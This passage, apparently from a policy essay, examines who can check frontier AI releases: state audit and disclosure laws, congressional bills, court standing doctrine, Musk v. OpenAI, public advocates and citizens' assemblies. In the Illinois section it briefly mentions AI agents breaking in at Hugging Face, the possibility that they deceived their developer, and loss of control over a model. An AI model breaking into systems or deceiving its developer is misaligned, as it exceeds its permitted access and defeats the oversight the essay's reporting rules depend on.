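SB 813 changed even more in the legislature. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a first version that gave developers immunity from civil suits over models that an approved private body had certified. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a later version that replaced immunity with a presumption that such developers had taken reasonable care, and another that set up a state commission on AI safety. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), includes neither immunity nor a commission. By 2028, a state agency must set up a system for designating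 expert auditors, but developers don't have to hire one to deploy a model. In a lawsuit over harm, an audit is relevant but not conclusive. The public therefore lost a commission that might have become a regulator, but injured people kept a fuller right to sue than the first version would have left them.

AB 1405 lets members of the public report an auditor's misconduct to the state, which will have a public register of auditors by 2029. An earlier version prohibited auditors from taking a job with a company for a year after auditing it. The final law prohibits them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, according to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor who hopes to work for the company afterward may therefore be tempted to audit it less strictly.

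Neither auditing law has much effect until another law makes audits compulsory. An analyst quoted by MLex (2026) expects such a law soon and calls 2027 "the year of the AI audit".

### The hospital under the Illinois law

Illinois has gone furthest. Its law is the only one that requires yearly independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It would do little for the hospital before a release.

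The developer must publish a report on a new model, including a summary of its risk assessments, "before, or concurrently with," deploying it. The hospital therefore might not learn of the danger until the weights became public. The report must provide a way to contact the developer, but the developer does not have to reply.

The assessments also cover only catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. A cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed the model to copy a hospital's patient records and the hospital lost $40 million, the attack would fall outside the definition on both grounds.

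The duty to report incidents has a similar gap. A developer must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The break-in at Hugging Face physically hurt nobody, so this law would have required OpenAI to report it only if it had caused a catastrophe, or if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially higher risk of one.

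Members of the public can report incidents too. The state must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. Critical incident reports are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, but from 2029 a yearly report will give anonymised totals.

From 2028 a large developer must also follow a safety framework that it writes and publishes. This requirement could affect releases more than any other part of the law. A company that promised in its framework not to publish a model with certain hacking skills would break the law by publishing one, and its auditor might find out. The law therefore makes a voluntary promise enforceable, but the company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

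The penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company that earns $50 billion a year takes in $3 million in about half an hour. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the Act gives the hospital no right to sue. Cities may not pass their own rules on frontier models.

The Act prohibits a large developer from deploying a model in Illinois unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid a fee. The statement lists the company's names, offices, main owners and contact people, but includes nothing about the model's safety. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day.

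### Why the states began with disclosure

The best defence of these laws is *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Ziosi and twelve others for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It describes a dilemma in which acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California responds by letting companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while the state checks their claims. That evidence can later support stricter rules.

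This is a sensible way to begin, because a legislature that knew little about frontier models might prohibit the wrong thing. Davis Wright Tremaine says in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three main state laws amount to a national standard in practice, since developers operate across the whole country. However, legislatures can learn from harmful releases only after people have been harmed, and the first compulsory audits don't start until 2028. Ziosi et al. accept that SB 53 should not be the last step.

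### Proposals in Congress

Congress has considered both setting stronger rules and removing state ones. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before deploying an advanced model, and would pay at least $1 million for each day they deployed one without doing so. As introduced, the bill does not require the model to pass the tests. The government would learn early about a dangerous model, but the bill does not provide a hearing for outside parties such as hospitals.

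The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems, according to De Mooy. She also describes an AI Incident Reporting Act that would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it received a report of a serious incident. Members of Congress would no longer have to depend on the press to learn of these incidents, but they would still be told only after the harm had happened.

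The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law when Slaughter and May reviewed the subject in the summer of 2026. The Senate proposal to require approval before release had not become law when Hashim, Irwin and Ford described it in December. Any bill that both houses have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

Attempts in Congress to override the states have also failed when they reached a clear vote. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump has since used executive orders to discourage state legislation. A single national rule would be easier for developers to follow, and it need not weaken the public's position. Illinois already allows a developer to follow a federal standard instead of much of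 the state's law, if that standard is at least roughly as strict and includes independent audits. Overriding the states without such a standard would take away even the published reports.

### Seventy-two hours' notice to a committee

A legislature that cannot decide each case might still require notice of each one. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for military AI systems that can start offensive cyber operations without a person approving each one, where those operations might harm civilian infrastructure. The government would have to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising deployment. The notice would identify the targets and foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had weighed whether the expected harm was proportionate. The committee could hold a closed session to question the technical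 staff who did the review, and would then publish a redacted summary.

The paper compares six oversight committees to see which could lawfully receive such a notice. Five have some access to classified material and can meet in secret. But a notice would concern a particular operation that is about to start or already running, and most of the committees are not allowed to examine those.

| Committee | Could it receive the notice? |
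|---|---|
| US intelligence committees | Yes for covert intelligence operations, but not necessarily for military ones |
| British Intelligence and Security Committee | No, unless the committee and the prime minister agree that the operation is over |
| Australian joint committee | No, its statute excludes particular operations |
| French parliamentary delegation | No, it may not see ongoing operations or the instructions behind them |
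| German control panel | No, it oversees the intelligence services but not the army's cyber forces |
| Indian defence committee | No, it has no right to classified briefings |

Malik and colleagues think this is deliberate, since governments agreed to share secrets on the understanding that legislators would not second-guess operations in progress. The comparison is their own reading of the statutes. Three separate runs of a language model also identified only one qualifying committee, though Malik and colleagues accept that this does not replace a second human reader.

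Most of these barriers protect the state's own secret operations, so they would not apply to a commercial release. A statute could require a developer to notify a committee, just as Illinois requires it to report incidents. Three features of the proposal would transfer well. The deadline runs from the decision to deploy, so nobody can avoid it by declining to find that a system is dangerous. The committee questions the people who ran the tests, who would find it harder to maintain a false account under questioning than in a written summary. To postpone the committee's review, the government must give reasons and allow the review once the operation ends, as a similar committee in Canada already requires.

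The notice would have to come earlier, some weeks before release, because the weights may already be online seventy-two hours after a company authorises publication. The committee could then hear the hospital's supplier in private and ask whether the repair would be ready. Because of *Chadha*, an American committee could not order the developer to wait. It could only press the company, warn the public in general terms, or alert an agency with the power to act.

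Legislators might also not look for problems. Malik and colleagues cite an older theory that politicians prefer to wait for complaints, because searching for problems is a lot of work and wins little credit. They hope a dated notice will prompt legislators to look, but they know of no test of this idea.

### Lobbying, delay and the case for legislatures

Voters can remove a legislature's members, an advantage it has over any body a company creates. A legislature also has the authority to decide between groups with opposing claims, such as patients who want a model soon and hospitals that need more time. A developer's directors can guess at the right balance, but they were not elected to make that decision.

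Lobbying weakens this advantage. In 2025 backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put more than $100 million behind Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports regulation. The hospital has no comparable sum to spend on either side. This doesn't show that money removed the prohibition from the RAISE Act, since Hochul's complaint about vague wording was reasonable. Illinois adopted compulsory audits despite the industry's spending.

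Legislators also depend on a small group of experts who move between companies and government. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the Anthropic trustee, is now listed at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser, is at OpenAI. Another writer has joined the California emergency office, which receives the companies' incident reports. These moves give both the state and the companies useful knowledge, but they make it harder to find advisers with no stake in the outcome.

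Legislative delay is harder to fix. The RAISE Act takes effect nineteen months after New York's legislature passed it, longer than Anthropic expected rivals to need to match its Mythos model. A legislature can tolerate this delay if it regulates the release procedure instead of particular models, because a right to notice and a hearing goes out of date more slowly than a list of dangerous skills.

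### Austria's vote on Zwentendorf

Voters can also decide directly. By 1978 Austria had finished building its first nuclear power plant, at Zwentendorf, but had not started it. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky, who supported the plant, called a binding referendum on a law allowing it to operate. On 5 November, 50.5% voted against the law, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. The plant never opened, and in December parliament banned nuclear power unless a new referendum approved it.

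The vote is a clear example of public power. The country had already spent billions of schillings on the plant, but voters could still avoid every risk of running it. A company that has trained a model but not released it is in a similar position, because it has already spent the money but has not yet exposed the public to the risks.

The vote also shows how crude a referendum can be. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote against a plant they might otherwise have accepted. Voters could not ask for extra safety equipment or a later start. People across the border in Czechoslovakia could not vote, though an accident might have reached them. The referendum also did not cover the pollution from a coal-fired plant that Austria later built nearby. A yes-or-no question on releasing a frontier model would leave out the option of hosting it without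 publishing the weights. A delay of months would also probably make a model obsolete, which was not a risk for the plant.

The United States has no national referendums, but about half the states let citizens put a proposed law on the ballot. In California, this required 546,651 valid signatures in 2026, and the vote could not take place before November. The best-known AI proposals there were about how chatbots treat children. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and OpenAI drafted competing measures, then announced a joint one in January 2026. The joint measure included provisions such as age checks and parental controls, but would not have let voters decide whether a model was released. OpenAI's role in drafting it shows that a company can help choose what voters are asked.

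A ballot measure would suit a general rule better, such as requiring independent approval before anyone publishes the weights of a model with dangerous hacking skills. Voters can decide whether they want such a safeguard without judging any particular model. But California's legislature cannot amend a law passed by the voters unless that law allows it. If the measure defined the dangerous skills and did not let the legislature amend it, correcting an outdated definition would take another statewide vote.

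## Courts and the right to sue

A person who loses a vote on AI can still sue an AI company. She doesn't need a majority or the company's permission, and a judge can order the company to hand over documents, pay damages or stop what it is doing. But she must have legal standing, the right to bring that particular complaint. In American federal courts, this requirement excludes most people who fear harm from an unreleased model.

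### The three-part test

Article III of the US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court explained what a plaintiff must show to meet this limit:

- an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent
- a causal link to what the defendant did, as opposed to the independent act of somebody else
- a likelihood that a court order would remedy the injury

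The wildlife group challenged a rule that freed federal agencies from consulting about endangered species when they funded projects abroad. Two members swore they had travelled to see the animals and intended to return. According to Justia's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Court held that a plan to go back at an indefinite time did not make the injury imminent. It added that standing is especially hard to prove when the plaintiff objects to how the government treats someone else.

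To win, a plaintiff with standing also needs a law that gives her a claim and evidence to prove it.

### Harm that has not happened yet

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending" to give plaintiffs standing. The injury these plaintiffs feared would happen only if officials targeted their contacts, used this law instead of another, got a special court's approval, succeeded in intercepting messages, and picked up the plaintiffs' own messages among them. Even if each of these five steps had an 80% chance given the ones before it, all five would happen only about a third of the time. The plaintiffs had already spent money on precautions, but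 the Court said that people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a speculative harm.

A hospital's lawsuit over a planned release it fears would depend on a similar chain of events. The developer would have to publish the model, and a criminal would have to get it working, choose that hospital and break in before the repair is finished.

The hospital's best precedent may be *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), in which the Court let farmers challenge the government's decision to deregulate genetically engineered alfalfa. Bees would probably carry its pollen into the farmers' fields, and the farmers would have to pay to test their crops. Like the hospital, they objected to a product that other people would use and that nobody could fully recall. In *Clapper*, the Court left room for such cases by accepting that a "substantial risk" of harm is sometimes enough for standing. But a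 judge would find it harder to predict which hospital a criminal will choose than where bees will carry pollen.

This makes it harder to sue over a danger that is large in total but small for each potential victim. Suppose 5,000 hospitals run the flawed software, and criminals will attack 50 of them at a cost of $40 million each. The expected damage is $2 billion, but each hospital has only a 1% chance of being attacked. In 2009 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from environmental groups, which said they had so many members that some would almost certainly visit the affected forests. Lower courts have sometimes been more lenient. In 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington let an environmental group sue over a chemical that gave each person about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer. A year later the same court required a substantial probability of harm as well as a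 substantial increase in risk, so the hospitals could not be sure the earlier decision would help them.

Creating a public body to approve models would not by itself solve this. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Court unanimously ruled against doctors who opposed abortion and wanted to reverse FDA decisions that had made the abortion drug mifepristone easier to get. Justia's *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) explains that the doctors neither prescribed nor used the drug, so they were challenging the regulation of other people. They argued that they might have to treat patients with complications. The Court replied that on this reasoning an emergency-room doctor could sue over a higher speed limit.

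Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024) summarises the resulting rule. Someone who challenges the government's treatment of another party must show that third parties will probably react in predictable ways that injure her. The hospital has a better case than the doctors in that case did, because criminals predictably use new hacking tools and its records are at risk. It would still have to show why criminals would probably attack this hospital.

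According to the law firm Reed Smith, both sides had told the justices that perhaps nobody could challenge the drug's approval if these doctors could not. Justice Brett Kavanaugh answered that the Court had never accepted "if not us, who?" as a basis for standing. Roll Call's *Supreme Court rejects challenge to medication abortion drug* (2024) reports that he called the courts the "wrong forum" and directed the doctors to the FDA, the president, Congress and elections. That advice is less useful to the hospital, because the doctors could petition the FDA but no American agency has to consider a hospital's objection to a frontier model.

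### Three plaintiffs before and after a release

A worried citizen, a vulnerable hospital and a state government might all want to sue in federal court over the publication of an AI model that can break into hospital records.

| Plaintiff | Before publication | After an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Worried citizen | No, because she shares her fear with everyone | Only if the attack harmed her, for example by exposing her medical records |
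| Hospital | Probably not, unless it can show a substantial risk to itself | Yes, if it was attacked |
| State government | Uncertain, but stronger if it runs hospitals with the flaw | Yes for its own losses, and probably for widespread harm to residents |

The hospital's $40 million loss is clearly an injury. The developer would say that a criminal caused it, but the hospital could reply that the attack was predictable. To win on the merits, the hospital would then probably have to prove negligence by showing that the developer owed it a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions. If the attacker used a hosted model, the developer's records might show the attacker's requests. If he ran published weights on his own machine, the hospital might never prove which model he used. The court also could not order a useful recall of published weights, so the hospital could hope only for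 compensation.

States have special advantages as plaintiffs. In 1907 the Supreme Court let Georgia sue over fumes that drifted in from copper works in Tennessee, and in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) it let Massachusetts, which was losing coastline, challenge the federal refusal to regulate greenhouse gases. A state can sometimes sue a company on behalf of its residents, but it generally cannot sue the federal government on their behalf. If a federal agency had approved an AI model, a state challenging the approval would need an injury of its own.

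A state can avoid many of the federal limits on standing by enforcing its own laws in its own courts, where Article III does not apply. However, current state AI laws mostly punish failures to file reports or follow procedures, and the penalties are small.

### Who can enforce a public purpose

Another way to sue would be to set aside the harm and argue that the company broke its promise to benefit humanity. Who can sue depends on the kind of promise, but the hospital can't sue over any kind.

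Only stockholders with a minimum holding can sue to enforce a public benefit corporation's public benefit obligations. Delaware law relies on people named in the trust document or appointed by a court to enforce a purpose trust. For Anthropic's trust, those people are the company and its larger long-term stockholders.

Attorneys general are traditionally responsible for protecting charitable assets. In California, nobody else could sue to protect them until 1964, when the state's supreme court extended that right to people with a "special interest", such as a charity's trustees. The court reasoned that attorneys general could not watch every charity by themselves, but it still wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public. That concern is reasonable for OpenAI's foundation, because about eight billion people could sue if everyone its mission is meant to benefit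 had the right to enforce it.

Donors can sometimes sue too. In 2005 a California appeal court let a foundation enforce the terms of a heart and chest surgery professorship it had funded at the University of California, Los Angeles. Elon Musk has made the best-known attempt to use this right against an AI company.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He sued it in a California state court in February 2024, dropped that case, and sued again in federal court in August. His central claim was that his gifts had created a charitable trust and that OpenAI breached it by becoming a commercial business.

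In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. According to Fortune (2025), Musk would have had no standing unless his gifts had created a trust. The judge called the question of whether they had "a toss-up" (Law360, *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*).

The judge ruled in January 2026 that Musk had standing to sue. The *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published on FindLaw, gives two grounds: Musk was the settlor (the person who created the alleged trust), and he had a special interest in enforcing it. OpenAI objected that his money had come through intermediaries, mainly charitable funds that legally owned it once he had paid in. The judge replied that these funds had paid OpenAI on Musk's advice. Rejecting his claim because of the intermediaries, she wrote, would make many charitable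 trusts much harder to enforce. She left it to the trial to decide whether he had attached any conditions to his gifts.

The trial did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. On 18 May 2026, a nine-person advisory jury took about 90 minutes to find that Musk had sued too late, and Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. The time limits were three years for the trust claim and two for the claim that OpenAI had unjustly enriched itself, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* notes that the verdict form told jurors to skip the remaining questions if they found the claims late.

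Musk said he would appeal. Because other claims in the case were unfinished, he first asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers for a separate final judgment on the ones he had lost. She had not granted it when Mondaq's account was written, after 10 August, and on 26 November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) mentioned only his promise to appeal. The remaining claims mostly concern competition. She has doubted whether they can succeed when AI companies compete so fiercely, and in July she appointed a mediator.

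The January order helps anyone who gives an AI charity money on clear conditions, though a ruling by one district judge does not bind other courts. It does little for the hospital, which gave OpenAI nothing. Musk's interests might even have conflicted with the hospital's, because one of the conditions he claimed to have attached was that OpenAI remain open source. If a court had enforced that condition, OpenAI might have had to publish models that the hospital would rather see kept on OpenAI's own servers.

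The lawsuit did make public evidence that no board or trust had released. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had to produce private notes from 2017, in which he wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". A hospital suing after an attack could similarly demand a developer's test results and internal warnings, but it would see them only after the damage was done.

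Even a plaintiff who sued in time might not have won what Musk asked for. Gold and Delouya (2026), in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*, report that he asked the court to return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, remove Brockman and Sam Altman, and undo the restructuring. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* describes the judge as deeply hesitant to undo the work of public officials, since the attorneys general of California and Delaware had negotiated over the same restructuring. If other judges share this reluctance, a weak settlement by an attorney general could limit what private plaintiffs can win.

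### What Congress can change

Many American environmental laws contain a citizen-suit clause, which lets "any person" sue a polluter or an agency that breaks the law. Congress could put one in an AI statute, but a citizen who sued out of worry alone would probably still lose. The Endangered Species Act has such a clause, and the Supreme Court held in *Lujan* that plaintiffs suing under it must still show a concrete injury.

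A statute cannot override the Constitution. Congress can create a new legal right and let people sue when someone violates it, but it cannot make a federal court hear a dispute that is not a "case" under Article III. The Supreme Court also worried that if every citizen could sue over every violation, judges would take over much of the president's constitutional duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed.

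In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list that included suspected terrorists. A federal statute let them sue over the bureau's careless methods, but the Supreme Court allowed damages on that claim only for the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses. The bureau had been just as careless with the rest, but the Court found that an unsent report had not concretely harmed them.

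Congress still has some room to let people sue. In 1998 the Court let voters sue for information that an election law entitled them to, treating the lack of information as an injury. An AI statute could similarly entitle hospitals to a summary of a model's cyber tests before the model is released. Since *TransUnion*, though, a hospital that sues would be wise to show what it could have done with the summary, such as disconnecting a vulnerable system.

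A right to a hearing would help even more. The Court explained in *Lujan* that someone who lives beside a proposed dam can sue if officials skip a required environmental study, without proving that the study would have stopped the dam. A hospital with the flaw could sue on the same basis if a review body approved a model without the hearing the statute required. It would need to show a real threat to its records, but not that the hearing would have changed the result. Executive Order 14409 provides no basis for such a suit, because it disclaims any enforceable right.

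Congress could also let private people sue on the government's behalf. Under the False Claims Act, a whistleblower can sue a company that has cheated the government and keep part of the money recovered. The Supreme Court accepted in 2000 that the whistleblower can rely on the government's injury instead of a personal one. An employee who knew that a developer had lied to a federal reviewer might be able to use a similar law. This would be the closest option to a federal suit without a personal injury, but a federal judge in Florida ruled in 2024 that letting whistleblowers sue under the False Claims Act unconstitutionally gives executive power to private people.

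State legislatures have more freedom to let people sue, since state courts need not follow Article III. California once let anyone sue over unfair business practices. Some lawyers used this right to press small businesses for settlements over trivial violations, and in 2004 voters limited it to people who had lost money or property. A state law allowing citizen suits over AI releases would need some protection against the same abuse.

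### Attorneys general, European complaints and public advocates

Attorneys general can sue without waiting for a victim to come forward, as Florida's has done over OpenAI's releases. They have investigators and can demand documents, but they choose which cases to bring. Most are elected and have many other priorities, and those in states that hope to attract AI companies may prefer not to sue them.

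European Union law allows complaints as well as lawsuits. A complaint costs little and does not require proof of an imminent injury, but under the AI Act, only companies that build on general-purpose models can file complaints about them. Under European data protection law, by contrast, a person who complains to her national data authority can go to court if the authority does not report on her complaint within three months. If the AI Act let the hospital complain and set a similar deadline, the hospital would at least get an answer.

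If the European Commission decided not to restrict a model, the hospital would find it hard to challenge that decision in the EU's own courts. Since a 1963 case about clementines, anyone challenging a decision not addressed to them has usually had to show that it affects them differently from everyone else in their position. If thousands of hospitals had the same flaw, none of them would pass that test. Approved consumer organisations can ask national courts to stop breaches of the AI Act that harm consumers collectively. It is less clear that they can do so for hospital patients, who may never have used the model, or over duties that only the Commission enforces.

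A publicly funded advocate would work better when many people each have a small stake. Most American states have one for customers of electricity and gas companies. Maryland has had a People's Counsel since 1924. When a utility asks to raise its prices, the advocate can take part in the case, question the company's witnesses, hire experts and appeal. A household that would lose $50 a year has no reason to hire a lawyer, even though a million such households would together lose $50 million a year. In many states a charge on the utilities funds the office, so customers pay for it through their bills.

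An AI advocate could represent the 5,000 hospitals in the same way, with security clearance to read test results that the hospitals could not see. This would be particularly useful in a 60-day review, because the advocate would already have staff and wouldn't spend the first weeks looking for a lawyer. But utility advocates are effective because regulators hold price cases in which they can appear. The United States has no such proceeding for frontier releases, so a legislature would have to create both the review and the advocate.

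The advocate would also have to decide whom to represent. Nearly all utility customers want lower bills, but some patients want a model released quickly while others worry about their medical records. Two advocates might be better, or one who can submit both arguments. Politicians can weaken the office, as Ohio's legislature did in 2011 when it cut the budget of the state's utility advocate by about half.

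### Delay, cost and rivals

Musk's federal case took 21 months from filing to verdict, while several generations of models came out, and it ended without resolving the main question. A plaintiff can ask for a preliminary injunction to stop the defendant until trial, but she must show that she will probably win and that she would suffer irreparable harm by waiting. A hospital could show irreparable harm more easily than it could show that it will probably win, because publishing weights is irreversible but few courts have considered what a developer owes to bystanders.

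Defenders of litigation can argue that the threat of a lawsuit affects release decisions before anyone sues. A developer that expects to pay damages for attacks that use its model has a reason to delay a dangerous model or keep it on its own servers. This is a good argument for liability, which also does not require a regulator to judge each release. The argument is weaker when victims cannot prove which model the attacker used, or when the damage would exceed everything the company owns.

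Lawsuits also favour people with money. After a $40 million loss, the hospital could probably find a lawyer who would work for a share of the damages, but before a release there are no damages to share. A plaintiff who wins a preliminary injunction must normally provide security to cover the defendant's losses if the order turns out to be wrong. If a 60-day delay would cost the developer $60 million, the security could be just as large. Judges may ask for much less in public-interest cases, but a hospital would not know this in advance. Citizen-suit clauses often let a winning plaintiff recover legal fees, and an AI statute could do the same.

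The richest potential plaintiffs are other AI companies. Musk started xAI in 2023, a year before he sued OpenAI, and OpenAI's lawyer called the case "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". In June 2026 another judge dismissed xAI's claim that OpenAI had induced one of its engineers to steal trade secrets (South China Morning Post, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). A third case, in which Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of shutting rival chatbots out of the iPhone, is due to go to trial before a Texas jury on 15 March 2027.

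A competitor with selfish motives can still be right, and it may be the only plaintiff with enough expertise to spot a false safety claim. But a right to sue before a release would be far more valuable to a competitor than these cases have been, because even a few weeks' delay could win it customers. A statute could limit that right to people who face an injury from the model itself, which would exclude claims over lost sales. A competitor could still pay a hospital association to sue, so the statute should also make plaintiffs disclose who is funding them.

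## Citizens' assemblies and juries

The nine jurors in Musk's case against OpenAI needed no special knowledge of AI. They heard both sides and reached a finding, which the judge could reject. A citizens' assembly uses a similar method for public policy. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, usually pay them for their time, and give them weeks or months to study a question and answer it.

### How an assembly works

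Most assemblies go through six steps.

1. Organisers send invitations to thousands of random addresses or telephone numbers.
2. They draw the members by lot from the people who accept, with quotas for traits such as age, sex, region and education, so that the group resembles the public.
3. The members hear experts and interested groups, and question them.
4. They discuss the evidence in small groups, each with a moderator.
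5. They write recommendations and vote on them.
6. The government or company that asked for the advice explains what it will adopt and what it rejects.

The balancing in step 2 is necessary because most people decline the invitation. When Britain's Parliament held a climate assembly in 2020, the organisers wrote to 30,000 addresses and got volunteers from fewer than 6% of them. Quotas can correct for too many pensioners or graduates, but not for a trait that nobody recorded, such as distrust of official meetings.

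In the Denizen podcast episode *Citizens assemblies*, Claudia Chwalisz, who founded an organisation that promotes assemblies, explains the appeal of choosing members by lot. Members cannot stand for re-election, so they need no campaign money and have less reason to listen to lobbyists. That would be an advantage in AI policy, where companies and investors have put more than $100 million behind one political group.

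An assembly can also address contradictions that remain unresolved in polls. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (2026) that polling indicates only broadly how the public may judge a proposal. Most Americans in the September CBS survey wanted AI development to slow down but also to go faster than China's. Assembly members who held both views would have to decide which they cared about more.

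### How many members an assembly needs

A larger random group is more likely to include minorities and to vote as the whole public would. The table shows the chance that a group contains nobody from a minority making up 5% of the public, and the chance that a view held by 60% of the public fails to win more than half the group's votes.

| Members | Nobody from a 5% minority | A 60% majority fails to win |
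|---|---|---|
| 12 | 54% | 33% |
| 50 | 8% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% |

Each member has a 95% chance of being outside the minority, so the chance that all 100 are outside it is 0.95^100, or 0.6%. The last column shows the chance that the 60% view gets half the votes or fewer.

These figures assume that organisers draw members at random from a large population, that everyone accepts, and that members vote as they would have on the first day. Real assemblies break all three assumptions. Quotas can guarantee a known minority its seats, refusals can make the group less representative than the table suggests, and members are supposed to change their minds when they hear good evidence. The table therefore shows only how far chance can distort a group, not the quality of its decision.

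A single member also represents a minority only weakly. A group that makes up 5% of the public should have about five of 100 seats, but a random draw has a 12% chance of giving it two or fewer. If people who depend on rural hospitals are such a group, the organisers would do better to reserve seats for them or call them as witnesses.

### The Cambridge board of 1976

Ordinary residents have already decided whether a risky new technology could go ahead in their city. In 1976 Harvard University planned a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. Some scientists feared that an altered microbe could escape and cause disease. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, held public hearings, and in July the city council asked for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments and later extended the halt.

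The city manager appointed eight residents to the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board rather than drawing them by lottery, and he chose people who did not do recombinant DNA research. They included a former mayor, a nun who worked in a hospital, a structural engineer, a doctor and a philosopher of science. The board spent more than 100 hours on hearings and discussion over about four months. At one session, scientists from each side argued their case and questioned the other side while the board listened as a jury would.

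In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research proceed under the new federal safety guidelines, with extra precautions. The council turned the advice into law the next month. The federal guidelines bound only federally funded researchers, but the city's law covered everyone, banned the most dangerous class of experiments, and created a permanent committee to inspect the work. Biotechnology companies later moved to Cambridge in large numbers, so the law clearly did not drive them away, though Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology probably attracted them more than the law did.

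The board is good evidence that lay people can learn enough to judge a technical risk, and that they do not automatically vote to ban what frightens them. Its recommendation was milder than many of the mayor's supporters wanted. But the board had two advantages that an AI assembly would lack. First, the researchers waited about seven months for its answer, longer than many frontier models stay at the frontier. Second, the danger came from buildings inside the city, where the council could send inspectors, whereas anyone in the world can download published weights.

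### Advice and binding power

The Cambridge board's findings took effect only because the council adopted them. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a scale for comparing such arrangements, the Democracy Levels, which measures how much of a decision an organisation has handed over to a democratic process. The paper's own examples mostly concern rules on AI persuasion. The table applies the scale to publishing a model's weights.

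| Level | What the assembly does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| 1 | Informs | The assembly gives advice, and the company interprets it as it likes |
| 2 | Specifies | The assembly writes a rule that applies unless the company vetoes it by a procedure fixed in advance |
| 3 | Binds | The company must follow the rule if that is feasible and legal |
| 4 | Starts automatically | A binding process begins whenever a model reaches a stated capability |
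| 5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how to hold such processes |

A company can be at different levels for different decisions. Ovadya and colleagues imagine a company at level 2 for model releases and level 4 for the document that governs how its models behave. They place Meta's Oversight Board at level 4 for individual posts and level 1 for general policy, and add that it was not designed to represent the public.

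A higher level is not always better, because if the members were badly informed or open to manipulation, a binding vote would make a bad decision harder to correct. Ovadya and colleagues therefore also ask about the quality of the process, the organisation's ability to carry out the result, and whether the public trusts it. They think the case for handing over a decision is strongest when it harms third parties, those people cannot reasonably opt out, and the harms are large enough to justify the process. Publishing a model that can break into hospital records meets all three conditions. Their list of suitable questions includes the safety thresholds that a model must meet before release.

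The scale does not account for who can revoke the power. A company could announce a level 3 process, follow it for a year, and cancel it when a rival pulled ahead. A legal duty to reply to an assembly within 30 days would rank lower on the scale, but the company could not cancel it.

### What companies have tried

AI companies have consulted the public several times, always at level 1. *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, an August 2026 essay by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore, is the source for the participant numbers for the Meta forums and the OpenAI programme.

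| Trial | Participants | Method | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Proposed rules for a model and voted on them online | A research model, and one clause in a model Anthropic released |
| OpenAI, Democratic Inputs to AI, 2023 | 10 teams from nearly 1,000 applicants | Built ways of consulting the public | Prototypes |
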